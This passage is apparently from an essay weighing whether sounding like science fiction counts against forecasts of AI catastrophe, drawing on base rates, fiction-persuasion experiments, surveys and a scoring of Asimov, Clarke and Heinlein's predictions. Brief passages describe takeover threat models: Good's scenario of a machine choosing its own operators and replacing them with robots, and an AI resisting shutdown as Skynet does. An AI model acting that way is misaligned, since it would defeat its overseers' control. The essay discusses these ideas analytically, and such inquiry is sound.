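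In a second example, 100 of 1,000 claims about very large changes again come true. Novelists have imagined most of the large changes that anyone can think of, so perhaps 95 of the 100 true claims resemble science fiction. If false claims resemble it as often as before, the ratio is 1.19, and the chance that a claim resembling science fiction comes true rises to 11.7 per cent.

| Invented claims | Come true | Prove false | Chance of coming true |
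|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, in either group | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| All kinds of technology, resembling fiction | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |
| All kinds of technology, not resembling it | 40 | 180 | 18.2% |
| Large changes, resembling fiction | 95 | 720 | 11.7% |
| Large changes, not resembling it | 5 | 180 | 2.7% |

Resemblance to science fiction counts against a claim in one reference class and in favour of it in the other. A person who says "that's science fiction" as a reason for doubt has therefore chosen a class, usually without saying so.

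Some futurists use large changes as their reference class. Christine Peterson, then president of the Foresight Nanotech Institute, said that a picture of the distant future that looks like science fiction might be wrong, but one that doesn't is "definitely wrong". io9's *Future Scenarios that Don’t Look Like SciFi Are Wrong* took its title from her remark. The Institute for the Future's *Dipping into science fiction to create more nuanced forecasts* quotes a similar rule from the futurist Jim Dator, that any useful statement about the future should at first seem ridiculous. The table's last row illustrates Peterson's rule with a large-change claim that doesn't resemble fiction and has only a 2.7 per cent chance. But neither Peterson nor Dator offered a count, and neither said that a ridiculous statement is probably true.

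In both invented groups, resembling science fiction changes the estimated chance that a claim is true by about two percentage points. The resemblance can't raise that chance much, because so many false claims also resemble fiction. Even if all 100 true claims did, the chance would rise only to 12.2 per cent. The resemblance could lower the chance further, but only if true claims hardly ever resembled fiction. For the chance to fall from 10 per cent to below 1 per cent, no more than seven of the 100 true claims could resemble it. Anyone who dismisses Hubinger's estimate outright because it sounds like science fiction is assuming something close to that.

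The filter's good record is also mostly due to the fact that most claims fail. In the group with all kinds of technology, a person who disbelieves every claim that resembles fiction will be right about 92 per cent of those claims, but someone who knows nothing about science fiction and disbelieves all 1,000 claims will still be right 90 per cent of the time.

Mildly discounting a claim because it sounds like science fiction is much easier to defend than refusing to believe it. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky wrote that over the last few centuries people who cried "Absurd!" had predicted the future worse than if they had said "I don't know". A commenter objected that he was thinking only of the absurd things that had happened, and that across all the predictions made in 1900, dismissing the absurd ones had probably worked better than he claimed. Another commenter pointed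 out how much overconfidence can hurt a forecaster's score. Suppose a forecaster gives ten claims a 1 per cent chance each, and one comes true. A common scoring method multiplies the probabilities the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Compared with someone who gave each claim 10 per cent, this forecaster scores about 2.4 times higher on the nine failures combined but 10 times lower on the success, which makes the overall score about four times lower.

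### A first question and a last one

**Screening off** happens when a weak sign stops mattering because someone knows more direct evidence on the same question. A forum comment about AI risk gives an example. Suppose a study shows that iPhone owners are more likely than otherwise similar people to own a MacBook. Someone who sees a stranger's iPhone can then reasonably think it more likely that the stranger has a MacBook. But anyone who wants to know will look at the stranger's laptop. It would be odd to check whether the iPhone is real or recheck the study instead.

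If the laptop turns out to run Windows and carry another maker's name, the phone no longer matters. Anyone who still wanted to argue that the laptop is a MacBook in disguise would need evidence from the laptop itself. The commenter thought that asking whether something has happened before, or whether novelists have written about it, was a fine first question "unless it is also one's last question".

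Yudkowsky argues that anyone who can calculate that a helium balloon will rise should trust the calculation, even though a rising object seems absurd because most objects fall. His historical example is Lee de Forest, who was accused of fraud in 1913 for selling shares in the Radio Telephone Company. De Forest had predicted that people would send the human voice across the Atlantic before many years, and his accusers called this absurd. He was right, and a buyer who wanted to judge the prediction should have asked how far the equipment could send a signal.

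Nobody can directly observe the AI systems of the 2030s. People have theories and tests on present systems, and the theories may be wrong. One reader of the "ridiculous" argument therefore said that technical arguments should only mostly screen off the heuristics. The post's author thought even this trusted arguments too much, because Marxists had once had strong arguments that capitalism would collapse. Someone who saw the laptop only in bad light should still give the phone some weight. But Bob's point that clever theories often fail applies to every theory about the future of AI, including the reassuring ones, whether or not anyone has made a film about it.

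It is also hard to know when to stop asking questions. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* describes a man who hears about evolution, replies that monkeys can't turn into humans, and decides that the idea is too absurd to think about further. He was using a quick rule, as leogao's sensible friends did, and the two cases feel alike to the person using the rule. A reasonable guide is to spend more time on claims that would matter more if true. Few people would ignore a 7.7 per cent chance of extinction, though the same chance that a new gadget will succeed is a good reason to ignore the gadget.

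Dismissing an idea as science fiction does more damage when specialists do it and everyone else assumes they have checked the arguments. In *Facing AI extinction* (*New Scientist*, 2023), an AI researcher recalls knowing the arguments that AI systems might seek power and resist shutdown, but supposing that researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, the researcher thought the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had ended in disappointment, so most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and they were too quick to call outsiders' worries science fiction. This is one person's account, but if it is right, unworried experts were often repeating the same quick dismissal rather than judging the arguments independently, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed to outsiders.

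### Fiction that came true

Another forum post argues, against people who want to discuss only the harms that AI does now, that many of those harms were once science fiction too. In the 1958 story "Thing of Beauty", a man discovers a machine that makes high-quality drawings, enters one in an art competition under a nephew's name and wins. In 2022 an image made with the program Midjourney won a blue ribbon at the Colorado State Fair. In Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World", also from 1958, a computer predicts crimes, and officers put a man under house arrest for a murder that nobody has committed. In "Judgment Day", a comic from 1953, robots discriminate against one another by the colour of their casing.

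A rule that excluded everything in science fiction would have excluded these too, so the author says it is unfair to apply it only to extinction. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the rule has no exceptions, but a much weaker one to someone who treats a resemblance to science fiction as only slight evidence against a prediction, because the author picked examples that had come true. Some of the matches are also loose. For example, robots that look down on other robots are not much like software that treats people unfairly.

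One reader thought the post had misunderstood what people mean when they call extinction "science-fictional". According to this reader, they mean that there is no clear sign of it and no obvious route to it through well-understood technology, and that it seems to need other things found only in stories, such as advanced nanotechnology. They don't mean that a story about extinction makes it impossible. On this view, if somebody still finds the danger imminent, stories have most likely influenced them. The reader also pointed out that faster-than-light ships, teleportation and antigravity are common in fiction and nowhere near happening.

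This version of the objection is much better than the plain comparison, but most of its strength comes from the lack of any signs of the development or any route to it. If someone supplied a route, the objection would fail, however many films had used the idea. The remark about being influenced by stories does not apply to a person who can give other reasons for their view.

### Who thought of it first

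The record does not support the historical claim in Krueger's rule about Hollywood that AI researchers did not come up with the concern. As Wilks relates, Turing warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. He called this a "new danger" and thought people should feel greatly humbled even if they kept control by switching off the power at strategic moments. Good wrote in 1959 that an explosion of machine intelligence could lead to a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

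By 1970 Good had thought about why being able to switch the machine off might not be enough. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good suggested the machine could recommend its own operators and choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. Good wanted an association to study such problems and hoped people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980.

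Fiction writers, however, were even earlier. In Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, robots destroy nearly all of humanity. Turing referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* when he wrote that machines might take control. In 1966 D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, a novel in which the superpowers race to build intelligent computers and one of the machines takes over the planet. Muehlhauser found that a writer named Cade made much the same argument that year. Muehlhauser concluded that these ideas had developed gradually as they passed from person to person.

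The worry did not come only from films, though the scientists and novelists who raised it were not independent sources. Turing's reasons can still be judged separately from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He thought that machines would not die and could talk to one another to sharpen their wits, and neither point depends on Butler's plot.

### Admitting the resemblance

People who warn about AI often deny that they mean anything like *The Terminator*. The Singularity Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote that a "robot rebellion" by resentful machines was science fiction. It thought the more plausible danger was that AIs would want scarce resources that people need to survive. Critics dismissed the group's own warnings as science fiction too, although the group also gave a reason for its dismissal.

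The forum writer skluug thinks these denials are a mistake. According to skluug, the film works and researchers worry for the same two reasons: people may one day build AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. Skynet does not hate anyone, and in the second film it fights back when its operators panic and try to shut it down. This resembles an argument many researchers take seriously, that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

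skluug accepts that some differences besides the time travel are real. The war in the film is a fairly even fight, while a superintelligent AI might win easily, which would make the real danger worse than the film. And some researchers expect a different kind of disaster, in which many AI systems gradually gain influence and then fail. skluug's main complaint is about honesty. Speakers who say that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describe machines exterminating humanity, will leave listeners wondering what they are hiding.

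The advice makes the discussion clearer but doesn't change how probable the danger is. skluug goes further and says that people write such stories because AI might really turn on humanity. But Bostrom's good-story bias is one reason not to treat the number of such films as support.

### Claims that lack evidence

Critics of extinction warnings can often object that the warnings are poorly supported, which is a better objection than that they resemble fiction. Bareis and colleagues tried to show this in detail. They selected 110 articles from the abstracts they found and kept 81 after closer reading. Almost none of these discussed what advanced AI would depend on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. A considerable share defined dangerous AI by consciousness or self-awareness, and these papers tended to assume, without showing how, that machines would acquire them.

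The reviewers were also suspicious of exact figures. One paper put the chance of human-level AI within the next few years at 5 per cent, and another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think that such numbers make an author look like an expert and a guess look like a measurement. This criticism is fair when readers can't see how the author reached the number. But a vague warning is even harder to check, since readers can at least ask what assumptions are behind a figure of 5 per cent.

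They offer a list of questions for judging papers of this kind: what would prove that human-level AI had arrived, what sort of growth the author expects, whether the author considers economic and material limits, and who gains from the attention. None of the questions is about whether a novelist has already told the story. Two of Krueger's rules, that nobody can explain how a takeover would happen and that nobody can test the claim, would fit well on the list.

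In one of the 81 papers, the philosopher David Thorstad made a sceptical case without mentioning fiction. He argued that hardware improvements were slowing, that research was becoming less productive, and that extraordinary claims about machine intelligence need extraordinary evidence. Anyone can check the first two points against figures for chips and research output, and change their mind if the figures change.

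Bareis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the futures in these papers are "wishful worries" rather than plausible possibilities that policymakers should prioritise. A paper that leaves out the supply of chips is incomplete, but the omission does not show that chips will run short. The reviewers admit that searching two academic databases misses critics who publish elsewhere, but it also misses advocates who publish elsewhere.

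Critics' claims also need evidence. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that scholars had rarely examined the objections that appear in the press. The paper closely examines the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. People who make this complaint often say that such talk increases hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the nearly eightfold rise in generative AI funding from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They thought it more likely that ChatGPT had attracted the money and then made people worry.

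## Experiments and surveys on how stories change beliefs

Critics who blame films for the fear of AI are making a causal claim, which researchers can test by giving a story to some people and not to others. Yudkowsky makes a similar claim when he supposes that a two-hour film must badly distort people's probability estimates. Most researchers, however, have asked how people feel about a technology or which policy they support, and few have asked about probability.

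The answers to these questions can differ a lot. Someone can find robots creepy and still think an uprising almost impossible. Someone else may want to ban autonomous weapons because it seems wrong for a machine to decide to kill, however reliable the machine is. A vivid film might also win viewers' support for a ban without changing their belief that a disaster has a 1 per cent chance. Fear and policy support matter in politics, but only the estimated probability directly shows whether people find a development plausible.

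### False facts in short stories

Psychologists began with facts unrelated to future technology. In *The Representation of Fictional Information*, Gerrig and Prentice (1991) used short stories to introduce invented facts, such as that mental illness is contagious. Readers later took longer to judge whether a statement about the real world was true if the story had contained an untrue version of it, which suggests that the story had affected what they thought they knew. In a second experiment, Gerrig and Prentice found signs that readers also kept the story's information partly separate. They concluded that people's memories of fiction are a hybrid, only partly merged with their real knowledge.

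In 1997 Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis gave students stories that contained weak, unsupported assertions. The students came to accept some of them, even blatantly false ones, but only when the story was set at another university rather than their own. Other researchers later repeated the experiment exactly, three times. Students again became more willing to accept the assertions, but the story's setting made no difference.

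In three experiments reported in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) gave people short stories containing information about the real world, some of it false, and tested their general knowledge after a short delay. A character might say, for example, that he wants to cross the Atlantic, the world's largest ocean, although the Pacific is larger. Readers used the stories to answer the test questions. In a later experiment with 72 students, those who had read a false answer in a story gave it 36.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent when the story had mentioned the subject without giving an answer. Making the narrator forgetful and undependable helped only a little, as students repeated 32.3 per cent of an unreliable narrator's errors and 40.6 per cent of a reliable one's.

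Relying on fiction in this way can sometimes help. In the same experiment, students answered 51.4 per cent of the questions correctly if the story had given the right answer, 30.6 per cent if it had given none and 21.2 per cent if it had given a wrong one. They gained about 21 percentage points from a true fact and lost about nine from a false one, so relying on stories helps if authors usually get such details right. Most authors have no reason to get the size of an ocean wrong. But a writer who needs a robot uprising for the plot will include one whether or not it is likely, and readers can't look up how likely it is.

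Warning readers that a story contains errors hardly helps. In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) gave students this warning, and the students relied on the stories as much as before. Using easier stories, which left readers more attention for spotting mistakes, made no difference either. A third experiment reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio and colleagues (2013) found that people repeated a story's errors even on questions they had earlier answered correctly and with the highest confidence.

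Most of these stories had ordinary settings, and a science-fiction setting seems to weaken the effect. *Meaning Through Fiction* (Appel, Krause and colleagues) describes experiments in which Rapp and colleagues (2014) put facts into either everyday or fantastic stories. Readers used information from both kinds of story, but less often from the fantastic ones. A strange setting may help people remember where they read something. The theory paper *Memory of fictional information* (2023) also holds that people can tell fact from fiction in memory, but argues that remembering the source can't fully explain how they do it.

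People may therefore learn less from *The Terminator* than the results about oceans suggest. The test questions also had answers that students could recall or look up, but nobody can look up the chance of an AI catastrophe.

### Absorption and the fiction label

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, came closer to measuring probability. They defined transportation as absorption in a story, which can make readers lose track of the room around them and of facts that contradict the story. They measured it by asking readers to rate fifteen statements, such as "The narrative affected me emotionally", on a seven-point scale.

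In their first experiment, 97 students read a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. Some read it as a newspaper report, with a bold notice at the top presenting it as fact, and others as a literary magazine piece, with a notice presenting it as fiction. The two groups were equally absorbed and held much the same beliefs afterwards. A third of the readers could not correctly say which kind of story they had read, but even among the 63 who could, the factual version was no more persuasive. Those who knew it was presented as fiction thought such violence slightly more common than did those who knew it was presented as fact.

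Green and Brock based their explanation on work by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who suggested that people believe what they read by default and have to make an effort to disbelieve it. Absorbed readers may make less of that effort. In the second experiment, with 69 students, more absorbed readers found fewer passages that rang false. But readers may also have been sensible to disregard the fiction label, since someone could be stabbed at a mall whether or not this particular murder happened, and Green and Brock had adapted the story from a true account. A fiction label might matter more for a story about time travel.

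Two of the questions asked for something close to a probability. Readers chose one of eight answers for how often someone is stabbed to death in the United States, and one of eight, from once in 50 years to once a week, for how likely a stabbing death was at an Ohio mall. In the first experiment, the more absorbed half scored 11.35 on the two questions combined and the less absorbed half scored 10.26, a difference of about one step on one scale. The gap was similar among the 69 students, though it could have been due to chance. It was smaller but statistically significant among 274 students in a third experiment.

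These figures don't show how much the story raised anybody's estimate, because both halves had read it. Green and Brock also did not control who became absorbed, and people who already thought stabbings were common might have found the story more gripping. To check, they asked 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before the reading. Those beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became, and the more absorbed students changed their minds more. The changes were clear in their views on psychiatric patients and on whether the world is just, but not in their estimates of how often stabbings happen.

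In a fourth experiment, with 258 students, Green and Brock used reading instructions to make some people less absorbed, and those readers agreed less with what the story implied. This is better evidence that absorption changes beliefs. But the story was about a starving boy and his dog on an ice floe, so the experiment does not settle the question about stabbings.

In a 2013 meta-analysis, Tukachinsky and Tokunaga found an average correlation of 0.32 between how absorbed people were in a story and how strongly they held the beliefs and attitudes it promotes. Differences in absorption would account for about a tenth of the differences in belief. The psychologists Appel and Maleckar note that stories' effects seem to last and may even grow over time.

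### "Killer robots"

Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using popular culture to frighten the public. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the effect of the name in a survey and found that support for a ban campaign was the same whether the question called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign against fully autonomous weapons.

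Carpenter and Kevin Young then ran an experiment, which they described on the political-science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for their views on autonomous weapons and which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, to remind them of science fiction before they were asked about the weapons. Neither this reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition.

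With about 500 people in each half of the sample, Young and Carpenter could easily have missed a true difference of a few percentage points. They also tested the effect of reminding people of films, not the effect of watching them. Someone who saw *The Terminator* years ago remembers it whichever questions come first, so the two halves could give the same answers even if the film had influenced both.

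The result for heavy viewers is harder to interpret because they chose to watch those films and may already have differed from other people. The order of the questions wasn't their choice, so the reminder probably affected their answers, unless the result was a fluke in a small group. But this doesn't show that their opinion came from films.

When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported that support for autonomous weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary. People seem to care more about what the weapons are for than about what campaigners call them. All of these results concern support for a weapon or a ban, and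 someone can oppose killer robots without thinking that robots will ever rebel.

### A film about a helpful robot

Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, in which a robot looks after an ageing jewel thief, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a science-fiction film about a time machine. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of how robots could help old people, by 1.00 point on a five-point scale, and the difference was still 0.97 points about two weeks later. But they were not noticeably more willing to use such a robot. The initial difference in willingness was 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about half a point either way.

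Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film increased acceptance indirectly. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that robots suited them, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. However, the researchers assigned only the films at random, so these two links are correlations. The researchers suggest that a clearer idea of a technology may also put some people off, and that they may have had too few students to detect an overall effect.

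Stories can also make people less uneasy about robots. In an experiment by Mara and Appel (2015), people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. Neither experiment shows that science fiction in general makes people like robots, since a film about a murderous robot might have the opposite effect.

Appel and colleagues could not have found out whether their film made robots seem more likely to arrive, because they told every participant in the questionnaire that service robots would be in wide use within a few years, and then asked how people felt about that.

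### Two recent experiments with non-fiction

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here randomly assigned people to read or watch fiction about AI. Two of them gave people different non-fiction texts, which at least shows how much a single reading can change someone's mind.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed answers from 815 American adults. Most of them read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, and describing the systems in human terms made little difference. A separate group of 97 read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet, three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards this group had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe.

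Hou and colleagues reported their results as Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The data fit a change in views of AI's effect on society more than 147,000 times better than no change. For views on safety testing, the factor was about 37. These figures measure the strength of the evidence that views changed, not the size of the change.

The result for safety testing is less secure than a factor of 37 suggests. Hou and colleagues asked one set of questions about testing before the reading and a different set afterwards, in the same order for everyone, so the different questions could account for part of the change. They also asked whether people might lose control of AI, for example by becoming unable to turn off an advanced system. The evidence was inconclusive on this question, which comes closest to asking whether a takeover is plausible.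 The reading may have worsened people's opinion of AI without making them think a takeover more likely.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI and randomly gave each of them one of four texts. One was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The others were a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy about several dangerous technologies, and a news article that did not mention extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated how much they agreed with nine statements, such as that AI systems can always be turned off if they misbehave.

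Respondents became slightly more concerned on some of the statements, but Field found no significant difference between the texts. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could have missed even a moderate difference. The result therefore doesn't show that the vivid scenario had no effect, or that experts are harder to influence than the public. At least one respondent objected to the form of the text, dismissing it as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

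### People who name films

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22 and 30 in 2024–25, excluding anyone who studied science or engineering or worked in computing. They asked the students separately what they could imagine and what they expected to happen. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it.

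About a third of the students used a film as shorthand. When an interviewer asked one student to imagine a very bad future, the student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!" Students found good futures harder to describe, and many mentioned only better healthcare or robots that do the washing-up. Some knew the plots without having seen the films, including one who had never watched *The Terminator* but felt influenced by it.

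These students took their pictures of disaster from films, but most did not expect the films to come true. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, while six thought it entirely unrealistic. The rest generally saw some truth in it, with a lot of exaggeration, and tended to put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's suggestion that people use films as if they were historical cases.

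A few students disliked the gloom of the films so much that they became more optimistic about AI. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film plot, although they did not test this. People can use film comparisons to reject an idea as well as to explain it. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one AI specialist in Field's survey named the idea that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies".

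Vicsek and Pinter's sample was small and unrepresentative. Interviews also can't show what caused a belief. People don't always know where their ideas came from. A student who mentions *The Matrix* may have got the fear from the film, or may have got it from the news and chosen a film the interviewer would recognise.

Larger surveys also have trouble showing that science fiction changes people's attitudes. Several have found that the amount of science fiction people watch is related to their attitudes to AI, robots and other technologies. But people who already worry about machines may choose to watch films about them, or something else may affect both the worry and the viewing. Suppose that only age matters. Of 100 young people, 80 watch a lot of science fiction, while of 100 older people, 20 do. However much they watch, 60 per cent of the young and 30 per cent of the old worry about AI.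 A survey of all 200 would find that 54 per cent of heavy viewers worry, compared with 36 per cent of light viewers, even though the films had no effect. Researchers can allow for age and other differences only if they have measured them.

### Few real cases to compare

In 2023, the cryptographer Matthew Green complained that some of the people worried about AI had seen *The Terminator* too many times. Drezner, who studies international politics, replied in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that people try to understand a new problem through whatever examples come to mind, which is the availability heuristic. History offers very few examples of a new technology that threatened to end the world, so they use fictional ones.

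Experts draw on science fiction too. Drezner's example is a *Financial Times* essay in which the investor Ian Hogarth warned about the race to build very powerful AI. Hogarth compared it with gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them, but he also mentioned *Jurassic Park*. Drezner thought the comparison with virus research might be the best anyone had found, and was surprised that people didn't mention *The Terminator* more often.

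If Drezner is right, people should rely less on films once they have real experience. The Budapest interviews fit this. Many students in the first round had never used an advanced AI system, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or similar programs, and they talked more about misinformation and lost jobs. But these were different students, and much else had happened in the three years between rounds.

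Drezner also says that people do not process fiction and non-fiction in fundamentally different ways. Green and Brock's result with the two labels supports this, but the experiments with fantastic stories suggest that the claim is too strong for science fiction. A shortage of real cases explains why a sensible person might think of Skynet first, but it doesn't make the invented cases more accurate. It is also a reason for that person to be less sure of any estimate.

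### Sudden or gradual progress

None of the studies discussed here measured whether fiction makes people expect sudden rather than gradual progress in AI. The closest evidence is about timing. The Budapest students put film-like disasters a century or more away, and before reading, 42 per cent of Field's respondents agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far off to worry about. Neither result shows whether respondents expected many intermediate systems before then.

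Researchers can use established methods to run experiments about technology that doesn't exist yet. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) describes studies that place people in a simulated future and record what they do. In one of them, people around the world made more than 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Such experiments test how people would behave if the technology arrived, not how likely it is to arrive or how quickly it would improve.

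To test whether films affect these expectations, researchers could randomly assign people to watch a film in which one machine suddenly takes over, a film in which many machines slowly gain influence, or a film without AI. They would need to ask participants how likely a specific event is by a specific date and, separately, how much warning they expect from earlier, weaker systems. They would also need to repeat the questions some weeks later, because a recently watched film may affect people's answers without changing their beliefs.

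## How often science-fiction writers' forecasts came true

People who pick up ideas from science fiction could still form accurate beliefs if its writers foresaw the future well. Anyone who credits fiction with foresight, as NPR's "Hollywood saw it coming" did, is relying on those writers' record of prediction. Researchers have scored hundreds of predictions by three famous authors, but they took the predictions from essays and interviews, so the scores don't measure how often the stories came true.

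### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* in response to people who doubted his claim that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and had warned against choosing only those famous for having been right about something big. Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted people famous for something else. He vaguely remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction", looked it up, and in 2022 asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the forecasts of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

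Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction. It searched them by pattern-matching and by hand, and dropped predictions unrelated to technology. Scorers sorted the rest into three groups: right, wrong, and ambiguous or near miss. They also graded each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. A prediction got 1 if it was already generally known, 2 if experts agreed on it, 3 if it was speculative but followed a trend, 4 if it went beyond the trend or was unusually detailed, and 5 if it was "prescient", with no trend to base it on.

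The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. It gives the number of correct predictions out of those that proved clearly right or wrong. Hard predictions are those with a difficulty of 4 or 5.

| Writer | All | Technology only | Hard | Hard, technology only, definite date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 5 of 6 |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 6 of 11 |
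| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 0 of 1 |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 "only unmanned ships will have landed on Mars", though a crewed expedition would be in the works. He also expected ground vehicles to increasingly travel a foot or two above the road, which they don't. Heinlein sometimes made contradictory predictions. He wrote in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

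Arb didn't use fiction as a source, so the study tests the writers' judgement when they were trying to predict the future. In an essay, Asimov could choose the future he thought likely, but in a story he also needed a plot. His 44 per cent therefore doesn't show how often the events of his robot stories came true, or how much weight a resemblance to those stories deserves.

### How firm the scores are

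Most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb generally assigned these the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions, so "30 years or more" is often an estimate. Only 18 resolved predictions were hard, purely technological and clearly dated, and 11 of those were right.

The percentages also leave out 69 predictions that Arb called ambiguous or near misses. If all of them counted as wrong, Asimov's score would drop to 35 per cent, Clarke's to 40 and Heinlein's to 28. Asimov's score on technology would drop from 73 per cent to 48.

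The difficulty grades are odd too. Clarke was right about 58 per cent of his hard predictions but only 45 per cent of the others, and Asimov also did slightly better on the hard ones. If the grades measured how unlikely a prediction looked when it was made, the hard ones should have failed more often. There were so few hard predictions that this may be luck. But the scorers could look up what had happened, and they may have rated predictions as harder when they knew they had come true.

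Vague wording leaves room for disagreement about the simple scores as well. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at the reader's front door, cash on delivery. Arb took this to mean commercial trips and marked it wrong. One reader thought Heinlein meant only that the technology would be ready if somebody paid for it. Others have disagreed about his record as a whole. In 1997 a critic named Rye called his predictions for 2000 laughably inaccurate, while John C. Wright, in *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions*, judged them bold and accurate on the whole.

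In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried to repeat a small part of the work with AI models. Arb had found 14 predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. OpenAI's o1 model matched 10 of them and gave seven of those the same score. The scores agree partly because Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring the model's generally harsher scores closer to Arb's. An earlier model, GPT-4o, found between six and 17 predictions in the same article, depending on the run. The denominator of a hit rate evidently depends on how a reader divides up the text, even when the predictions are fairly explicit.

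### "Fine", or rounded up

Karnofsky thought Asimov looked quite impressive, Heinlein unserious, and Clarke solid but hard to judge. He called the overall record "fine", but admitted he had no numerical standard for the word. *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) gave Arb's own verdict that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

Karnofsky expected his colleagues' forecasts about advanced AI to do better than the three writers' forecasts had. The writers had mostly guessed, without giving probabilities or much reasoning, whereas his colleagues had spent thousands of hours on their reports and had trained themselves to state their uncertainty. He thought that even if the AI forecasts did only as well as Asimov's, people should take the possibility they described seriously.

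A software engineer who had graded other futurists objected to nearly every step. The engineer started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that most had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Of those who could be scored, the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7 per cent right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. The engineer thought they knew their subjects only superficially and applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to everything. People with deep knowledge of a field did much better. One programmer, for example, was right on about half of nine predictions about computing. The engineer admitted that picking the successful forecasters from memory could have biased the comparison.

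The engineer accused Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up. Leaving near misses out of the total overstates the writers' accuracy, because a near miss is still a miss. Some entries that Arb marked right were hardly predictions. One was a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable, and another said only that something "may well" happen. The engineer also thought it unfair to defend precise forecasts about AI with hit rates from vague statements.

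These objections lower the scores, but the engineer accepted that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still score well above the futurists on Wikipedia's list. The objection to Karnofsky's conclusion about AI is more damaging, because a forecaster can state probabilities and write a long report and still be guessing the most important number.

The three writers also may not be representative of science-fiction writers in general. One of Karnofsky's readers suggested that authors whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous might not have remained among the Big Three. Another pointed out that Asimov wrote a great deal of popular science and appeared on television to discuss the future, which made him an unusual novelist. A typical science-fiction writer's record could be worse.

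### Kurzweil, Kahn and Wiener, and the Bryce study

People who scored professional forecasters' predictions have found similar success rates and similar disagreements. In 1999 Kurzweil published a long set of predictions for 2009 and 2019. According to Karnofsky, a 2013 project found about as many true or weakly true predictions for 2009 as false or weakly false ones. A 2020 project rated 52 per cent of the 2019 predictions outright false, and false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one.

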